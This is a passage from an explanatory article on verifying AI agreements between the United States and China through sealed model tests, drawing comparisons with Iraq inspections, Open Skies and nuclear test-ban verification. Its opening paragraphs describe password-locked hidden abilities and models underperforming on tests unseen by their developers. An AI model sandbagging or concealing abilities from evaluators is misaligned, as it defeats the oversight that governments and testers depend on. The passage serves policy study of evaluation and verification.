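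A model may also behave differently during the test. A developer could train it to hide a dangerous ability unless the user enters a password. The sealed test would then correctly show that the right model had passed, but the result would be misleading. Testers usually look for traces of an ability and try to strengthen them, but Harack and colleagues warn that a well-hidden ability might leave no traces. Inspectors could estimate how capable the full model should be by studying the developer's training code and using it to train small models, but that code may be the developer's most valuable secret.

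The model might also underperform without its developer's knowledge. Scher and Thiergart think it may be impossible to prove that testers have brought out the full ability of a sufficiently advanced system. They suggest that intelligence agencies look for signs that a country is using much stronger models than it submitted. The effects of such models might be visible in the economy or on the battlefield, but probably not if the country used them only for hacking or AI research.

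### Where the comparisons fail

Iraq accepted inspectors under coercion, and neither the United States nor China can coerce the other like that. Either could refuse a test or leave the agreement, so the safeguards would have to satisfy both. Being able to refuse protects both states from an inspectorate like UNSCOM, but it also means testers would lack UNSCOM's right to follow evidence to any site.

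Open Skies members could share their photographs because a photograph of an air base only records what is there, whereas anyone with a copy of an AI model can use it. Members of an AI agreement could therefore safely share only the least detailed results, such as a score. Sharing the model's weights or a successful method of attack would spread the danger.

Mistakes would also be harder to correct, so model weights need stronger security than photographs. If an Open Skies crew broke the rules, the host could complain and watch the next flight more closely, and the pictures would slowly go out of date. A developer cannot recall leaked weights. The model would lose commercial value as better ones appeared, but it would be just as able to help someone make a weapon.

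AI is easier to inspect in one respect, because a developer can send a copy of its model to a neutral site, where the machines can erase it after the test. Iraq could not move its security headquarters to a neutral country, and inspectors searching it for forbidden weapons would remember whatever else they saw.

### Why some researchers would accept the leakage

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty could leak sensitive information and would give up the American lead in AI. They still think it worthwhile because they believe a race to build superintelligence could lead to human extinction, and that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is unacceptable. Someone who thinks the chance is far smaller could reasonably reject the treaty. The argument also supports halting dangerous development more directly than it supports testing, since a test helps only if governments act on a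 bad result.

Harack and colleagues argue that imperfect checks can work well together. If a cheat has a 20 per cent chance of getting past one check and a 5 per cent chance of getting past another, the chance of getting past both is 1 per cent. This holds only if the checks are independent, and a corrupt official with access to both systems could defeat them together. Each extra check may also leak information itself.

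Daley thinks limited monitoring could be worthwhile if both countries expect to keep developing AI and neither expects a short lead to become permanent. Each would then gain more from early warning than from secrecy. A government that expected to win a lasting advantage soon would have little reason to take part.

Daley wants technical trials to begin before the two governments commit themselves to negotiating positions. The Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the system for verifying the nuclear test ban treaty. Daley says AI would need much shorter cycles, perhaps starting with unofficial exercises or with each country running its own trials in parallel. Bucknall and colleagues point to the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists worked on ways to monitor nuclear tests during the Cold War.

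American and Chinese engineers could begin with a model whose weights are already public, as *Attestable Audits* did. They could practise sealing the questions, attacking the machines and checking the result, and neither country would have to reveal a secret model.
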